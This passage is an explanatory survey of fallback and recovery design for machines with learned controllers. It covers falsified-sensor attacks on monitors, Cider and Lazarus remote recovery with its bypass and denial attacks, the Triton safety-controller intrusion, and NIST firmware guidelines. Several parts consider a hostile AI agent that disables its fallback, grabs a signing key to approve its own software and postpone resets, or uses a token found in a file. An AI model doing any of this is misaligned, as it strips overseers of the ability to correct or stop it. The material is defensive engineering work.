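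A fallback also needs enough control over the machine to undo what the learned system has done. In Al-Eryani's analysis, the fallback's commands must be able to affect the machine more strongly than the learned controller's, as they could on Romagnoli and colleagues' simulated drone.

Al-Eryani tested the limit on a simulated mobile network in which a learned program moves traffic between cells and a simple fallback controller takes over when a cell nears overload. An attacker's phones added real traffic to one cell. The fallback kept the network within its limits with up to 2 extra sessions per period but failed with 5. The monitor had correct readings and called the fallback correctly, but the fallback could not shift traffic fast enough.

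The rover's fallback can slow down and stop but not steer or reverse, so it could not avoid a trolley rolling towards it. The delivery drone's landing controller may fail even with full command of the motors if the agent has flown until the battery is nearly empty. The trigger should therefore depend on the energy needed to land as well as on the drone's height and speed.

### False measurements

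Wan and colleagues' bound holds whatever the learned system proposes, but every action in the approved set has to be safe in the machine's actual state, and the gate has only measurements to judge that by. They prove a limit on what any gate can do when the measurements are ambiguous. Suppose the drone is at either 20 metres or 2 metres, and the agent proposes a fast descent, which is safe only from 20. Then

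a + b + d ≥ 1

where a is the chance that the gate approves the descent at 2 metres, b is the chance that it refuses at 20 metres, and d measures how well the readings distinguish the two heights, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the readings are identical in both cases and the designer tolerates a 1% chance of wrong approval, the gate has to refuse at least 99% of the safe descents. With d at 0.3, it still has to refuse at least 69%.

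A designer can avoid this problem, though not by making the gate cleverer. The gate could approve only actions that are safe at both heights, such as hovering, or hand over to a landing controller that descends slowly enough to touch down safely from either. It must not rely on what the agent reports. Wan and colleagues warn that a rule waiving the check whenever the learned system reports high confidence would let a hostile system bypass the gate.

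Al-Eryani considers measurements that someone has falsified on purpose. The main theorem ignores random measurement noise and covers a monitor that calls the fallback only when the machine has left its normal operating region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against q false sensors only if, no matter which 2q sensors are removed, the remaining readings would still be enough to tell whether the machine has left that region.

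A drone needs three altimeters to tolerate one false reading and five to tolerate two. If it has only two, and one reads 20 metres and the other 2, the monitor cannot tell which is false. With a third, the monitor can use the reading that two altimeters agree on. But if an attacker controls two of the three, the two false readings outvote the correct one. Five altimeters would leave three correct readings to outvote the two false ones.

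In Al-Eryani's simulation of six mobile cells, the monitor had eight measurements, enough to tolerate one false reading, and the attacker falsified two. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never triggered the fallback, while the load rose to almost 53 times the limit. A conventional monitor, which used the best overall fit to the readings, was partly misled but still acted in time. The attack also needs an accurate model of the system, and a 1% error in the attacker's model made the attack detectable in 92% of trials.

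The safest monitor in the simulation assumed the worst state that the readings allowed. It kept the load below 60% of the limit, but an attacker can make such a monitor trigger the fallback at will. On the delivery drone, this would prevent parcels from arriving, which is much better than a crash.

Adding sensors that the attacker cannot influence helps more than adding ordinary ones. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, Al-Eryani's network could tolerate one false measurement from the phones. With three, the counters could determine the load by themselves, even if all six measurements from the phones were false. A monitor that reads only messages from learned agents has no trusted measurement to check them against. Al-Eryani built one that scored agents by how well their reports agreed, and it missed the attack because every agent had accurately reported the same false data.

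Nesti and colleagues' rover gets this right by connecting the lidar to the safe domain, which then passes the distances to the neural network. On the delivery drone, the flight controller should likewise have its own altimeter and motion sensors rather than rely on the agent's computer for height readings.

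## Devices that an outside server can force to recover

A fallback layer can keep a machine from crashing, but somebody still has to clean or replace the software that failed. In some of the designs so far, they have to do it in person. A Chromebook with damaged firmware needs someone to plug in a USB stick, and only someone with physical access can update the helicopter's stored software. A company with thousands of devices spread across a continent can't send someone to each one.

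*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) describes Cider, a system that lets a server repair such devices over the internet, even if an intruder fully controls their software and resists the repair (threat level 2). The researchers assume that the server and the hardware can be trusted and that attackers have no physical access. Their talk slides, *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the IoT*, give the example of a company that manages smart traffic lights across California. If an attacker took over all the lights through a weak password, then without remote recovery the company would have to send technicians to reset them by hand.

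Data centre machines often carry a second processor, with its own operating system and network access, through which an administrator can reinstall everything else. A second processor is too expensive for a small sensor or a traffic light, so Cider uses the device's ordinary processor and adds very little hardware.

### What "dominance" means

Xu and colleagues say that a server dominates a device if it can force the device, within a bounded time, to run any code the server chooses. For a traffic light, the bound might be one hour. The code might be a corrected version of the normal software, or just a routine that flashes the red lamp until a correction is ready.

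To force a device to recover, an outside server must be able to make it restart. Otherwise, an intruder could stay in control by never switching the device off. The device must also start only software that the server currently approves, or it could restart straight into the intruder's software.

The approval step goes further than secure boot, which refuses to run altered software but doesn't replace it. If Cider's start-up code finds software that the server doesn't approve, it gets an approved version from the server and installs it. The server can also change which versions it approves, which prevents rollback attacks without the version counters that a Chromebook needs.

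### From reset to running software

Cider protects itself with latches, which software can switch on but only a reset can switch off. A write latch stops software from changing a region of storage, and a read-write latch also stops software from reading it. Each reset switches the latches off, so Cider's start-up code can update itself and then switch the write latch back on before any other software runs. A Chromebook's write protection stays on through every restart, so Google can't correct the code it protects remotely.

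A start goes as follows:

1. The device resets, and the processor runs Cider's start-up code.
2. That code reads a secret number unique to the device and derives keys from it. The device uses these keys to prove to the server which device it is and what software it has. The code then closes a read-write latch over the secret.
3. If an update is waiting in storage, the code checks the server's signature on it, installs it and resets the device. Cider can replace its own files in this way too.
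4. If no update is waiting, the code closes a write latch over Cider's program and data.
5. The code computes a hash of the main software and looks for a boot ticket, a signed message in which the server approves one more start.
6. If the ticket is valid and the hash has not changed since the last start, the code sets a timer and hands control to the main software. Otherwise it sets the timer and runs a recovery program. This program asks the server for either a ticket or new software, saves the answer and resets the device.

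Each boot ticket works only once because it contains a nonce, a random number that the start-up code replaces at every start. The main software can read the nonce but not change it. While the device is running normally, the main software sends the nonce to the server and stores the signed reply for the next start. If it has done this, the device doesn't have to wait for the network when it restarts.

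The recovery program needs networking code, which is large and exposed to attack, so Cider treats the program as no more trustworthy than the main software and closes all the latches before running it. An intruder who broke into the recovery program could delay a repair but not change the start-up code. If the intruder attacked the program again after every reset, the company would need its internet provider to block the attack before the repair could succeed.

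In Xu and colleagues' design, trusted and untrusted code never run on the main processor at the same time. The design therefore doesn't need a hypervisor to keep them apart, and neither can slow the other down through a shared cache.

The hash check can detect altered software, but a neural network that flies badly with unaltered files would pass it. The server would keep sending the device tickets until a person or a monitoring program noticed the problem. Xu and colleagues leave that detection to the administrator.

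### A timer that only the server can postpone

An ordinary watchdog timer can't force a compromised device to restart, because an intruder's software can keep servicing it. According to Nozomi Networks' *Tengu*, a July 2026 analysis of malware that infects Linux devices, Tengu takes over the watchdog and services it only while its main process is running. If someone stops that process, the device reboots, which gives the malware a chance to start again.

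Cider uses an authenticated watchdog timer, which only a fresh signed message from the server can postpone. At start-up, Cider gives the timer a time limit, such as one day, and the server's public key. Nothing can change these settings until the next reset. To postpone that reset, the main software has to:

1. ask the timer for a nonce;
2. send the nonce to the server, with proof of which software the device started;
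3. pass the server's reply, called a deferral ticket, to the timer.

The ticket contains the nonce, a number of seconds and a signature. If the nonce and signature are correct, the timer adds the seconds. An intruder can't reuse an old ticket because its nonce is wrong, and can't write a new one without the server's private key. The helicopter's timer was stricter because it could not be postponed, but it forced a healthy machine to restart about once a second.

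A healthy device under Cider should rarely face a forced reset. The main software can check when the next one is due and save its work or restart at a quiet hour. Before replacing the software, the server can send a short ticket that lets the device finish what it is doing.

A boot ticket already stored on the device can let an intruder stay past the time limit. Suppose the server detects an intrusion when a device has 24 hours left on its timer and a valid boot ticket in storage. The server stops sending tickets, but the intruder can stay for those 24 hours. The device then resets and uses the stored ticket. If the intruder has not changed the hashed files and gets back in through the same flaw, they have another 24 hours. The device starts the recovery program only after the second reset, so the intruder can stay for about 48 hours in total. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the extra boot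 and suggest a shorter time limit to compensate.

An intruder controlling the delivery drone's motors could crash it from 20 metres in about two seconds, so recovery within even an hour would be far too slow to prevent a crash. Cider can restore the drone's software afterwards, but something else has to land the drone.

### Safe mode

A device that can't reach the server gets no tickets, even if nothing is wrong with its software. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest storing a second, simpler program on the device, behind a write latch. This program, which they call safe mode, does the device's essential work and leaves out anything that might let an intruder in, usually by keeping the network hardware switched off.

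One example is a lift. Its normal software operates it and sends measurements to the server so that engineers can spot when the lift needs maintenance. In safe mode the lift still carries passengers but sends no measurements. Little is lost, because they could not have reached the server anyway. After a while, the timer or the safe-mode program resets the device, and the start-up code tries to reach the server again.

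Safe mode is a fallback layer that starts when an attempt to reach the server fails. Its write latch matters as much as its simplicity, because if the main software could alter the safe-mode program, an intruder could change that program and then wait for a network failure.

### When software can reset the storage chip alone

A latch that opens at a reset is safe only if the reset also puts trusted code back in control. Xu and colleagues found that two of their three test boards were not wired to connect these events properly.

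Both boards store their software on an eMMC chip, a common type of flash storage with its own controller. At start-up, Cider can make chosen areas of the chip read-only until the chip next resets. This works as a write latch if the storage chip and the processor always reset together.

On the first board, a HummingBoard Edge, they did not. Software could operate the storage chip's reset pin by itself, while the processor kept running. Without a further protection, an intruder could have defeated Cider as follows:

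1. Cider closes the write latch and hands control to the main software.
2. The intruder takes over the main software and resets only the storage chip.
3. The chip restarts with its write protection off.
4. The intruder overwrites Cider's start-up code.
5. The timer runs out and resets the whole device, and the processor runs the intruder's start-up code.

Every component would have worked as its manufacturer intended, and the timer would even have helped the intruder by restarting the device into the altered code.

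Xu and colleagues solved this with a newer eMMC feature that keeps the write protection on through a reset unless software first sends a secret number. Cider sets the number during installation and stores it encrypted, behind the read-write latch. After a full reset, Cider's start-up code can read the number, unlock the chip and reset it. The main software can still reset the chip, but it can't read the number, so the protection stays on.

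The second board, a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, had the opposite fault. Its circuit held the storage chip's reset pin permanently at the "do not reset" voltage, so the chip stayed write-protected even when the processor restarted. This kept intruders out, but it would also have prevented Cider from updating its own code or replacing the protected nonce at each start. The researchers soldered a wire from the pin to the board's external reset signal and connected the timer to the same signal, so that one pulse resets both the processor and the storage.

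The third board, a small Nucleo, has its processor and flash memory on one chip. A built-in firewall blocks access to Cider's part of the memory until the next reset, and any attempt to bypass the firewall resets the device.

Xu and colleagues' general rule is that resetting the processor must also reset any other component that can write to memory or restart the processor by itself, and that a latched component must never reset separately. The delivery drone's designers could test for the first fault by closing the latch, triggering every reset that software can reach, one at a time, and trying to write to the protected region after each.

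### Results on the three boards

The time from reset to the start of the main software depended mostly on whether the device had a boot ticket:

| Board | Without Cider | With a boot ticket | Without a ticket | With a software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 6.42 s | 15.60 s |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 8.61 s | 20.80 s |
| Nucleo | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 17.50 s | 30.20 s |

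With a ticket, the delay on the two larger boards was under half a second. The Nucleo took more than four seconds because its slow processor took longer to do the same cryptographic calculations. The update in these tests was only 4 kilobytes, so a real update would take longer.

Once the main software was running, Cider slowed test programs by 0.28% to 0.64% when the device fetched a deferral ticket every minute, and by at most 0.16% when it fetched one every five minutes. Most devices would need a ticket only every few hours.

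The timer is a separate microcontroller connected to the main board by two data wires and a reset wire. It costs less than $3 in bulk, and Xu and colleagues estimate that a different pair of chips would cost less than $1. The Raspberry Pi also needed a $2.09 security chip because it has no built-in read-write latch.

The trusted code is larger than the simple design suggests. On the HummingBoard it is about 23,000 lines, compared with about 8,400 for the Bao hypervisor. About 7,000 of the 23,000 lines are the recovery program and its networking, and much of the rest starts up the memory, processor and storage. A system that guarantees the device can be made to work again has to include this code in its trusted part, though a system that only has to keep secrets can leave it out.

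Xu and colleagues argue that most bugs in the start-up code would be harmless, because no untrusted program has run since the reset, so nobody can arrange the conditions that trigger them. The code first checks the signature on any data from outside, using a library with a mathematical proof of correctness. The argument is good, but it depends on the latches and on the strength of the signatures. A level 3 system would probably concentrate on the networking code and the wiring.

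The tests covered speed and compatibility. Standard versions of Windows and Linux ran for a day on the larger boards without trouble. Xu and colleagues report no attempt to break into a protected device, so the case for Cider's security depends on their analysis.

### Lazarus: the same protections without extra chips

On a device that costs a dollar or two, a separate timer may be as complex as the device itself. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes Lazarus, a successor to Cider that needs no additional security chips. Like the later variant of the helicopter controller, Lazarus relies on the secure and ordinary sides of ARM TrustZone, but it uses a version for small microcontrollers.

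At start-up, Lazarus assigns its own part of the flash memory to the secure side. The ordinary side can't undo this before the next reset, so the division works as a latch. The timer is the chip's ordinary watchdog, which Lazarus also assigns to the secure side. Most watchdogs can count only a few minutes, so the secure side also keeps a counter to extend the delay. With a one-minute watchdog and a counter set to 10, the secure side restarts the watchdog ten times and then lets it reset the device. Only a valid deferral ticket restores the counter.

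Lazarus also defends against attempts to disable the device permanently. Flash memory wears out after too many writes, and hostile software can destroy it within minutes by rewriting it constantly. Hostile software might also put the chip into a deep sleep that stops the timer's clock, so the reset never comes. To prevent both attacks, the main software must go through the secure side for every flash write and every change of power mode. The secure side limits the number of writes and blocks any sleep mode that would stop the timer.

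The Wi-Fi module is harder to protect because it is a separate computer with its own firmware. If an intruder overwrote that firmware, the device could never reach the server again. The researchers disabled the module's update function by wiring one of its pins to a fixed voltage, but they concede that a flaw in the module might still let an intruder in. The delivery drone's radio would need the same protection.

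Lazarus can update nearly all of its recovery code remotely. The device derives its identity partly from a hash of that code, so an updated device would look new to the server, which could not verify that the old device had installed the update. Lazarus therefore gives the device and the server a shared secret, which the updated device uses to prove that it is the same device and has the new code. Only the small first program that handles this secret stays fixed.

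Lazarus started in about 1.4 seconds with a boot ticket, 3.4 seconds without one, and under 16 seconds when it had to install new software. Fetching a ticket every minute took 0.8% of the processor's time. The secure side has just under 5,000 lines of Lazarus's own code, plus cryptographic and hardware libraries. Lazarus's disadvantage compared with Cider's separate timer is that part of this code runs alongside the intruder's software on the same chip.

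### A router that changed one bit

Cider and Lazarus both assume that nobody can block the network for long. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of network flooding attacks in late 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. That may reassure the owner of an air-quality sensor, but the figure covers only flooding, which is easier to notice than some other ways of cutting off a device.

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024), in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, used a much quieter attack. They connected a Lazarus device to its server through a Raspberry Pi that acted as the Wi-Fi router. After the device started normally, the router changed one bit in the messages and corrected each checksum so that the network would still deliver them. The signatures no longer matched, so the server refused to issue tickets.

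The device's last ticket soon ran out and the device restarted. The demonstration program then waited indefinitely for the server to accept its new certificate, which the router prevented. An hour later the timer reset the device, and the same thing happened again. *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (Al Atiiq, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the article, reports that the device worked for 59.83 seconds of the first hour, or 1.66% of the time. If the attack had continued, the device would have done no useful work in the later hours.

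Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's redesign adds two programs. When the main software can't get a ticket, the device restarts into a checking program, which tries to get one. If it succeeds, the fault is probably in the main software, and the server can send a correction. If it also fails, the network is probably at fault, and the device switches to a minimal program that runs without tickets. Under the same attack, the switch took 1.69 seconds, and the device worked for 3,598.31 seconds of the hour, or 99.95%.

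This figure counts the minimal program as normal operation. In the prototype, that program reads a sensor and saves the measurements on the device, so a user who needed them on the server would get nothing until the attack ended. The comparison also puts Lazarus at a disadvantage, because *The Lazarus Effect* had suggested a safe mode but left it to each product's developer, and the demonstration program had none. The experiment is still a useful warning to developers, because changing one bit per message was enough to disable a device that had healthy software but no safe mode.

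The researchers' second attack is less convincing. They used a known flaw in FreeRTOS, the operating system Lazarus was protecting, to make the network connection fail at every start. To reach the flaw, they had to modify the demonstration software so that a program could request an enormous message queue. They report that Lazarus could not recover from such attacks, but that seems too strong, because its recovery program doesn't run on FreeRTOS and should still have been able to download a corrected version.

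The researchers put the prototype's checking program in ordinary memory because the secure side's memory was too small, and Al Atiiq notes that a real product must move it. The redesign added 23,209 lines of code, but most of them run only during an attack.

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann knew of no product that used Cider, Lazarus or anything similar, but manufacturers can build on a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. *Cyber Resilient Module and Building Block Requirements* (2022) sets requirements for latches and watchdogs in recoverable devices. The group's *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up* describes the same division of work as Cider's, with an authority outside the device setting the rules and a small engine inside it carrying out repairs.

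### Failing safe or staying useful

A designer has to decide in advance what a device will do when it can't reach the server. Carrying on as normal would be the most useful option, but it would defeat the timer, because an intruder's software could postpone a reset by falsely reporting that the network was down. The device therefore has to restart first and let protected code check whether the server is really unreachable.

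What a device should do without a ticket from the server depends on the machine. An air-quality sensor can wait, because its readings are useless until they reach the server. A traffic light can flash red, which slows traffic but is safe. A lift can run normally without its network functions. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann mention pacemakers, for which even a short wait would be unacceptable, so their essential function must never depend on a ticket.

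Keeping a device useful without tickets also has drawbacks. While the minimal program runs without them, the server can't force the device to do anything, so that program has to be simple and write-protected. An attacker who controls the network can also keep the device in the minimal program. In Al Atiiq and Gehrmann's design, the device returns to normal only after the server confirms that the connection works, and it waits longer before each new attempt. This stops an attacker from repeatedly switching the device between the minimal program and normal operation, but a healthy device with an unreliable connection could also spend long periods in the minimal program.

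The server is the other weak point, because anyone who controls it can choose the code for every device. Xu and colleagues set out to create this power. If an AI agent administered the server, or found its signing key in a file as the PocketOS agent found its token, the agent could approve its own software and postpone its own resets. The key therefore has to be kept out of the learned system's reach as strictly as the recovery image.

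For the delivery drone, the company could use a Cider-style timer on the AI agent's computer and allow takeoff only if the timer has enough time left for the whole flight. If the timer ran out anyway, the agent's computer would restart while the separate flight controller held position or landed. The flight controller should not need a ticket in the air, because a lost signal could then reset the only computer able to land the drone.

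## Triton: a safety controller left open to reprogramming

The attacks on the helicopter and the rover were tests that researchers ran on their own machines. In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant in the Middle East, using malware that researchers call Triton, TRISIS or HatMan. The intruders gained the ability to reprogram the controllers while the plant was running, but errors in their own software led to their discovery. No learned system was involved, but the intruders were intelligent and patient, and they targeted the fallback itself, much as a hostile system at threat level 3 would.

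### What a safety instrumented system does

In a chemical plant, ordinary controllers keep temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system monitors for dangerous conditions and shuts the process down when it detects one, for example by cutting off the heat or stopping a flow of gas. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, explains that the safety controller usually acts on equipment that the ordinary controllers need in order to run, so the ordinary controllers can't override the shutdown. The safety system therefore both triggers the plant's fallback and carries it out.

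This plant used Triconex Tricon controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, and the controller drops any processor whose output differs from the other two. In many safety controllers, if all the processors fail, the output cards can still switch the equipment to a preset safe state.

Voting protects against random faults, such as a flipped bit in one processor's memory. It does little against an intruder who loads the same altered program into all three processors, because they will then agree.

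### From the office network to the controllers

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders entered the company's corporate network, then moved through the plant's control network to the safety system. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the intruders were in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. Poorly configured firewalls and valid login credentials helped them, according to MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*.

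*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Triton then loaded a program into the controller over the same connection that the plant's engineers used. The program exploited a previously unknown flaw in the firmware to gain full rights, then added code to the copy of the firmware running in memory. It also altered a self-check that compares the running copy with the stored one. After that, the intruders could send network messages to read and change the controller's memory and run their own code there.

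The stored firmware was better protected than the running copy. Invensys, which then made the Tricon, explains in *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010) that upgrading a module's firmware requires removing the module from its rack and using tools that the company did not supply to customers. Triton changed only the copy in memory, so it needed neither step. A full reset like the helicopter's would have removed the added code, but the intruders could have installed it again.

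### The shutdown that exposed the intruders

The FBI says the intruders used Triton at the plant in June 2017 and again in August. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports two emergency shutdowns. Support staff for the plant's safety system did not at first suspect an attack, according to Jeffries and colleagues. The company called in security specialists only after repeated failures, and the specialists found the intruders. MITRE reports that operations stopped for more than a week.

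Dragos argued soon afterwards that an insecure safety system is not dangerous in itself, as long as it still fails safe. The plant's system did fail safe, but only because the attackers made mistakes. CISA tested a version of the malicious code with the known bugs fixed and confirmed that it could run arbitrary code on a Tricon. According to the Department of Justice, the intruders wanted the safety system to appear to work normally while the plant ran in an unsafe condition.

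Disabling the safety system would have caused an explosion only if something also pushed the process past its limits. CISA thought it very likely that somebody had built a second tool to do this, although none had been found. Dragos considered physical damage much harder to achieve than a shutdown, because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the particular plant and any mechanical protections. To stop production, an attacker only has to make the safety system trip when nothing is wrong.

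US officials have not named the plant, but Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the security firm CyberX blamed Iran for the attack, a suspicion investigators have since abandoned. In 2018 Mandiant attributed the malware with high confidence to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020, and in 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of one of its programmers, Evgeny Gladkikh.

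The FBI says that after the August attack the same group broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. The indictment alleges that in 2018 the conspirators also tried and failed to hack a US company that ran similar refineries.

### The key and its four positions

A Tricon has a physical key switch on its main rack, which sets what other computers may do to it:

| Position | What connected computers can do |
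|---|---|
| RUN | Read data, but not change it |
| REMOTE | Also change values that engineers have marked as writable |
| PROGRAM | Load new programs |
| STOP | The safety program does not run |

Invensys expected plants to leave the switch in RUN, remove the key and store it securely. Even with every password in the plant, an intruder on the network could not then load a program until someone turned the key at the controller. A Chromebook's write-protect pin also relies on physical access.

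Dragos found that the refinery's switch was in PROGRAM while the plant was operating. The safety system was also reachable from the plant's other networks. Both went against Schneider's own manuals, which tell customers to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to leave a controller in PROGRAM. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, repeats these instructions.

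### Would the key have been enough?

Dragos concluded in 2017 that arbitrary changes to the program are impossible when the switch is in RUN, so keeping it there would have made manipulation much less likely. This is correct for Triton, which ICS-CERT confirms could deliver its code only if the switch was in PROGRAM.

CISA found that, once installed, the added code responded to network messages whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back to RUN would not have shut the intruders out. The intruders, who had already spent a year in the company's network, could also have waited for an engineer to select PROGRAM, which is sooner or later necessary to make a legitimate change.

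Another weakness is that the key doesn't disconnect anything. Software reads the key's position and decides which messages to accept. The switch has three sections, one for each processor, and each processor reads its section as a two-bit number, such as 1 for PROGRAM and 2 for RUN. The processors vote on the result, so a single broken contact cannot open the controller to changes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed this point in 2012 while evaluating the Tricon for nuclear plants. Its guidance called for a physical disconnection or hard-wired logic. The NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* shows that the manufacturer asked the NRC to state more clearly that the key provides no physical disconnect and "instead sets 2 bits within the software". The NRC agreed. Elsewhere the same document calls the switch a "physical interlock", which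 is true only in that a person has to turn it. These documents concern the nuclear version, but the refinery's controllers were from the same generation and probably worked the same way.

A Chromebook's flash chip enforces its own write protection, whereas a Tricon relies on firmware to read the key's position, so anyone who controls the firmware can change what that position does. The key is still useful because an intruder first has to find a way into the firmware.

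A stricter design than the Tricon's was available. The NRC's 2016 evaluation of new protection equipment for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California covers a Tricon and a second system, the ALS, working side by side. The ALS has a two-way maintenance link that works only if someone physically connects it and a separate enabling signal is on. Its other links to the maintenance computer can send data but are electrically unable to receive any. The Tricon accepts changes to certain parameters even in RUN, provided that staff have first taken the affected function out of service with a separate switch and the maintenance computer has confirmed this. That exception has sensible safeguards, including a control room alarm, but it means that RUN is not entirely read-only.

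### Flaws that work in RUN

In 2020, new catalogue entries made public several older flaws in Triconex equipment. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes two in the communication module, the card that connects the controller to the network. One lets an attacker disable the card, though the safety program may keep running, and the other lets an attacker replace the card's firmware. An attacker can exploit both with the key in RUN, because the card has its own operating system and neither attack needs the main processors.

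The second flaw is more serious because malware could stay on the card and monitor the main processors until an engineer turned the key to REMOTE or PROGRAM, then load itself into them. Because all network traffic passes through the card, the malware could also hide the change from the engineers' software. Dragos expects other manufacturers' safety controllers with add-on network cards to have similar weaknesses.

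Schneider had already fixed these flaws but had not publicly documented them. GCVE (2020), a public database of software flaws, lists a related flaw that Schneider fixed in May 2013, about seven years before it received a catalogue number. Plant managers deciding whether an update was worth the disruption would not have known what the update fixed.

The key alone would therefore have stopped Triton as written. It probably would not have stopped the attackers for long if they had found a flaw in the network card, since they had the skill to find one in the main processors and the patience to wait for maintenance.

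### New versions and standards

The government's investigation found two flaws in Schneider's products, although Dragos had reported in 2017 that Triton exploited none. Schneider fixed the problem in version 11.3 of the controller's software, released in June 2018. It then released the Tricon CX 11.4, which ICS-CERT describes as compliant with IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. The FBI warned in 2022 that older, vulnerable controllers were still in use.

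Newer controllers also check a digital certificate before they accept programming. CISA calls this a stop-gap at best, because the certificate is stored on the engineers' workstation. An intruder who controls that computer can use the certificate to sign malicious changes, as the PocketOS agent could use a token it found in a file. A physical key switch doesn't have this weakness, so the certificate should supplement the switch, not replace it.

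Security rules already existed in 2017. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, had required an assessment of their security risks since its second edition in 2016. The part of IEC 62443 that covers plant owners' security programmes received a second edition in 2024. But the refinery's most obvious failures breached the manual that came with its controllers, and a newer standard helps only if somebody checks the controllers' mode switch. A 2025 advisory in GCVE's database still includes an instruction to customers never to leave their controllers in "Program" mode.

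### Why maintenance keeps reopening the switch

Plants leave controllers open to reprogramming because locking them slows work. Engineers must stop a Tricon's safety program to replace all of it, but they can load smaller changes while it runs. This is attractive because stopping a safety controller may mean stopping production. If the switch is already in PROGRAM, an engineer can make these changes from a desk, without fetching the key and walking to the cabinet.

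Connecting the networks also saves effort. Dragos explains that a shared network needs less wiring and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their ordinary screens. Many sites also let engineers reach control equipment from their office computers. If a firewall let data out but blocked programming, an engineer would have to go to the safety workstation in person. That seems reasonable, because safety programs change much less often than ordinary control programs. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for sites that only need the data.

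Maintenance needs can soften the official rules too. In its draft evaluation of the Tricon, the NRC said plants should prevent anyone from connecting the programming computer while the controller was performing its safety function. The manufacturer asked the NRC to replace "prevented" with "controlled", and the NRC accepted, leaving the details to each plant's procedures. The request was practical, since staff sometimes need the connection, but the change replaced a ban with a procedure that people have to follow every time.

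The FBI and Schneider both recommend an alarm that sounds whenever the key is in PROGRAM, as a reminder to staff. On the nuclear Tricon, however, this alarm exists only if the plant's engineers write it into the safety program. An intruder with Triton's control over the firmware could probably silence it. A spare contact on the switch, wired directly to a lamp in the control room, would be harder to tamper with.

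The delivery drone's company would face the same temptation, because its technicians will occasionally need to correct the protected landing code. A service switch on the drone should physically control the flash chip's write protection, instead of sending a number to the flight controller. The motors should not start while the switch is in the service position, so that a technician who forgets to turn it back will find out before the drone flies. The technician should also disconnect the AI agent's computer before turning the switch, in case software on that computer is set to change the landing code once write protection is off.

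Some protections have no programming connection. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, dikes that contain spilled chemicals, and safety logic built from electrical relays, which is less exposed to hacking. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, even if an intruder has reprogrammed every controller in the plant.

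## Server firmware: the NIST guidelines and how boot checks have failed

A Tricon's key switch did not protect its network card, because the card ran its own software. A server that runs a large AI model has many such parts. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) lists those that commonly contain their own rewritable firmware, including the main processor, the graphics chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, network cards, disk drives, and some power supplies and fans. One machine may have tens or hundreds of small processors running such firmware.

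The most powerful of them is usually the baseboard management controller (BMC), the second processor that lets administrators reinstall a data centre machine remotely. They can also use it to switch the server on or off and update much of its firmware, even if the main operating system has crashed.

A company that runs an AI agent on the server can use the BMC as a fallback, because the BMC can cut the server's power from outside the agent's operating system. If the agent or an intruder controls the BMC, the company can no longer rely on it to cut the power or trust any repair made through it.

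### Why reinstalling the operating system is not enough

Suppose the delivery drone's company rents a server for a second agent, which plans routes for the whole fleet. An intruder gains full rights on the server. The provider then wipes the disks, installs a clean operating system and returns the server to service.

Regenscheid divides a computer into the platform, meaning the hardware and firmware that start it, and the software the platform then loads. Replacing all the software leaves the platform unchanged, so altered firmware in the BMC or a network card survives a reinstallation. That firmware can start before the new operating system and may have enough access to infect it.

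An intruder can also do damage by erasing firmware. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns that an attack on firmware could leave a machine unusable, either permanently or until its manufacturer reprograms it. A data centre could lose many servers this way even if all the data on their disks stayed intact.

### What the NIST guidelines ask for

Regenscheid wrote the 2017 public draft of SP 800-193, NIST's guidelines on protecting firmware. NIST announced the final version on 4 May 2018 in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* NIST's earlier guidelines had covered only the firmware that starts the main processor. As of April 2024, NIST's document history listed no revision after the 2018 version. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a newer specification for server security chips, still followed the 2018 guidelines in June 2026.

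The guidelines have three principles. In Regenscheid's draft, each has its own root of trust:

- Protection means that nobody can change firmware without authority. The root of trust for update holds a public key and the code that checks the signature on each new version.
- Detection means noticing when firmware has changed anyway. The root of trust for detection checks the firmware before it runs, and has to keep working after a successful attack on that firmware.
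- Recovery means restoring a good version. The root of trust for recovery obtains a genuine copy and starts the repair.

Software running under the main operating system must not be able to interfere with these roots of trust, and firmware must treat anything it receives from that system as untrusted. A part that is too simple to check itself, such as a fan controller, may rely on another part to check it. That other part must meet the requirements itself, and the two need a secure connection.

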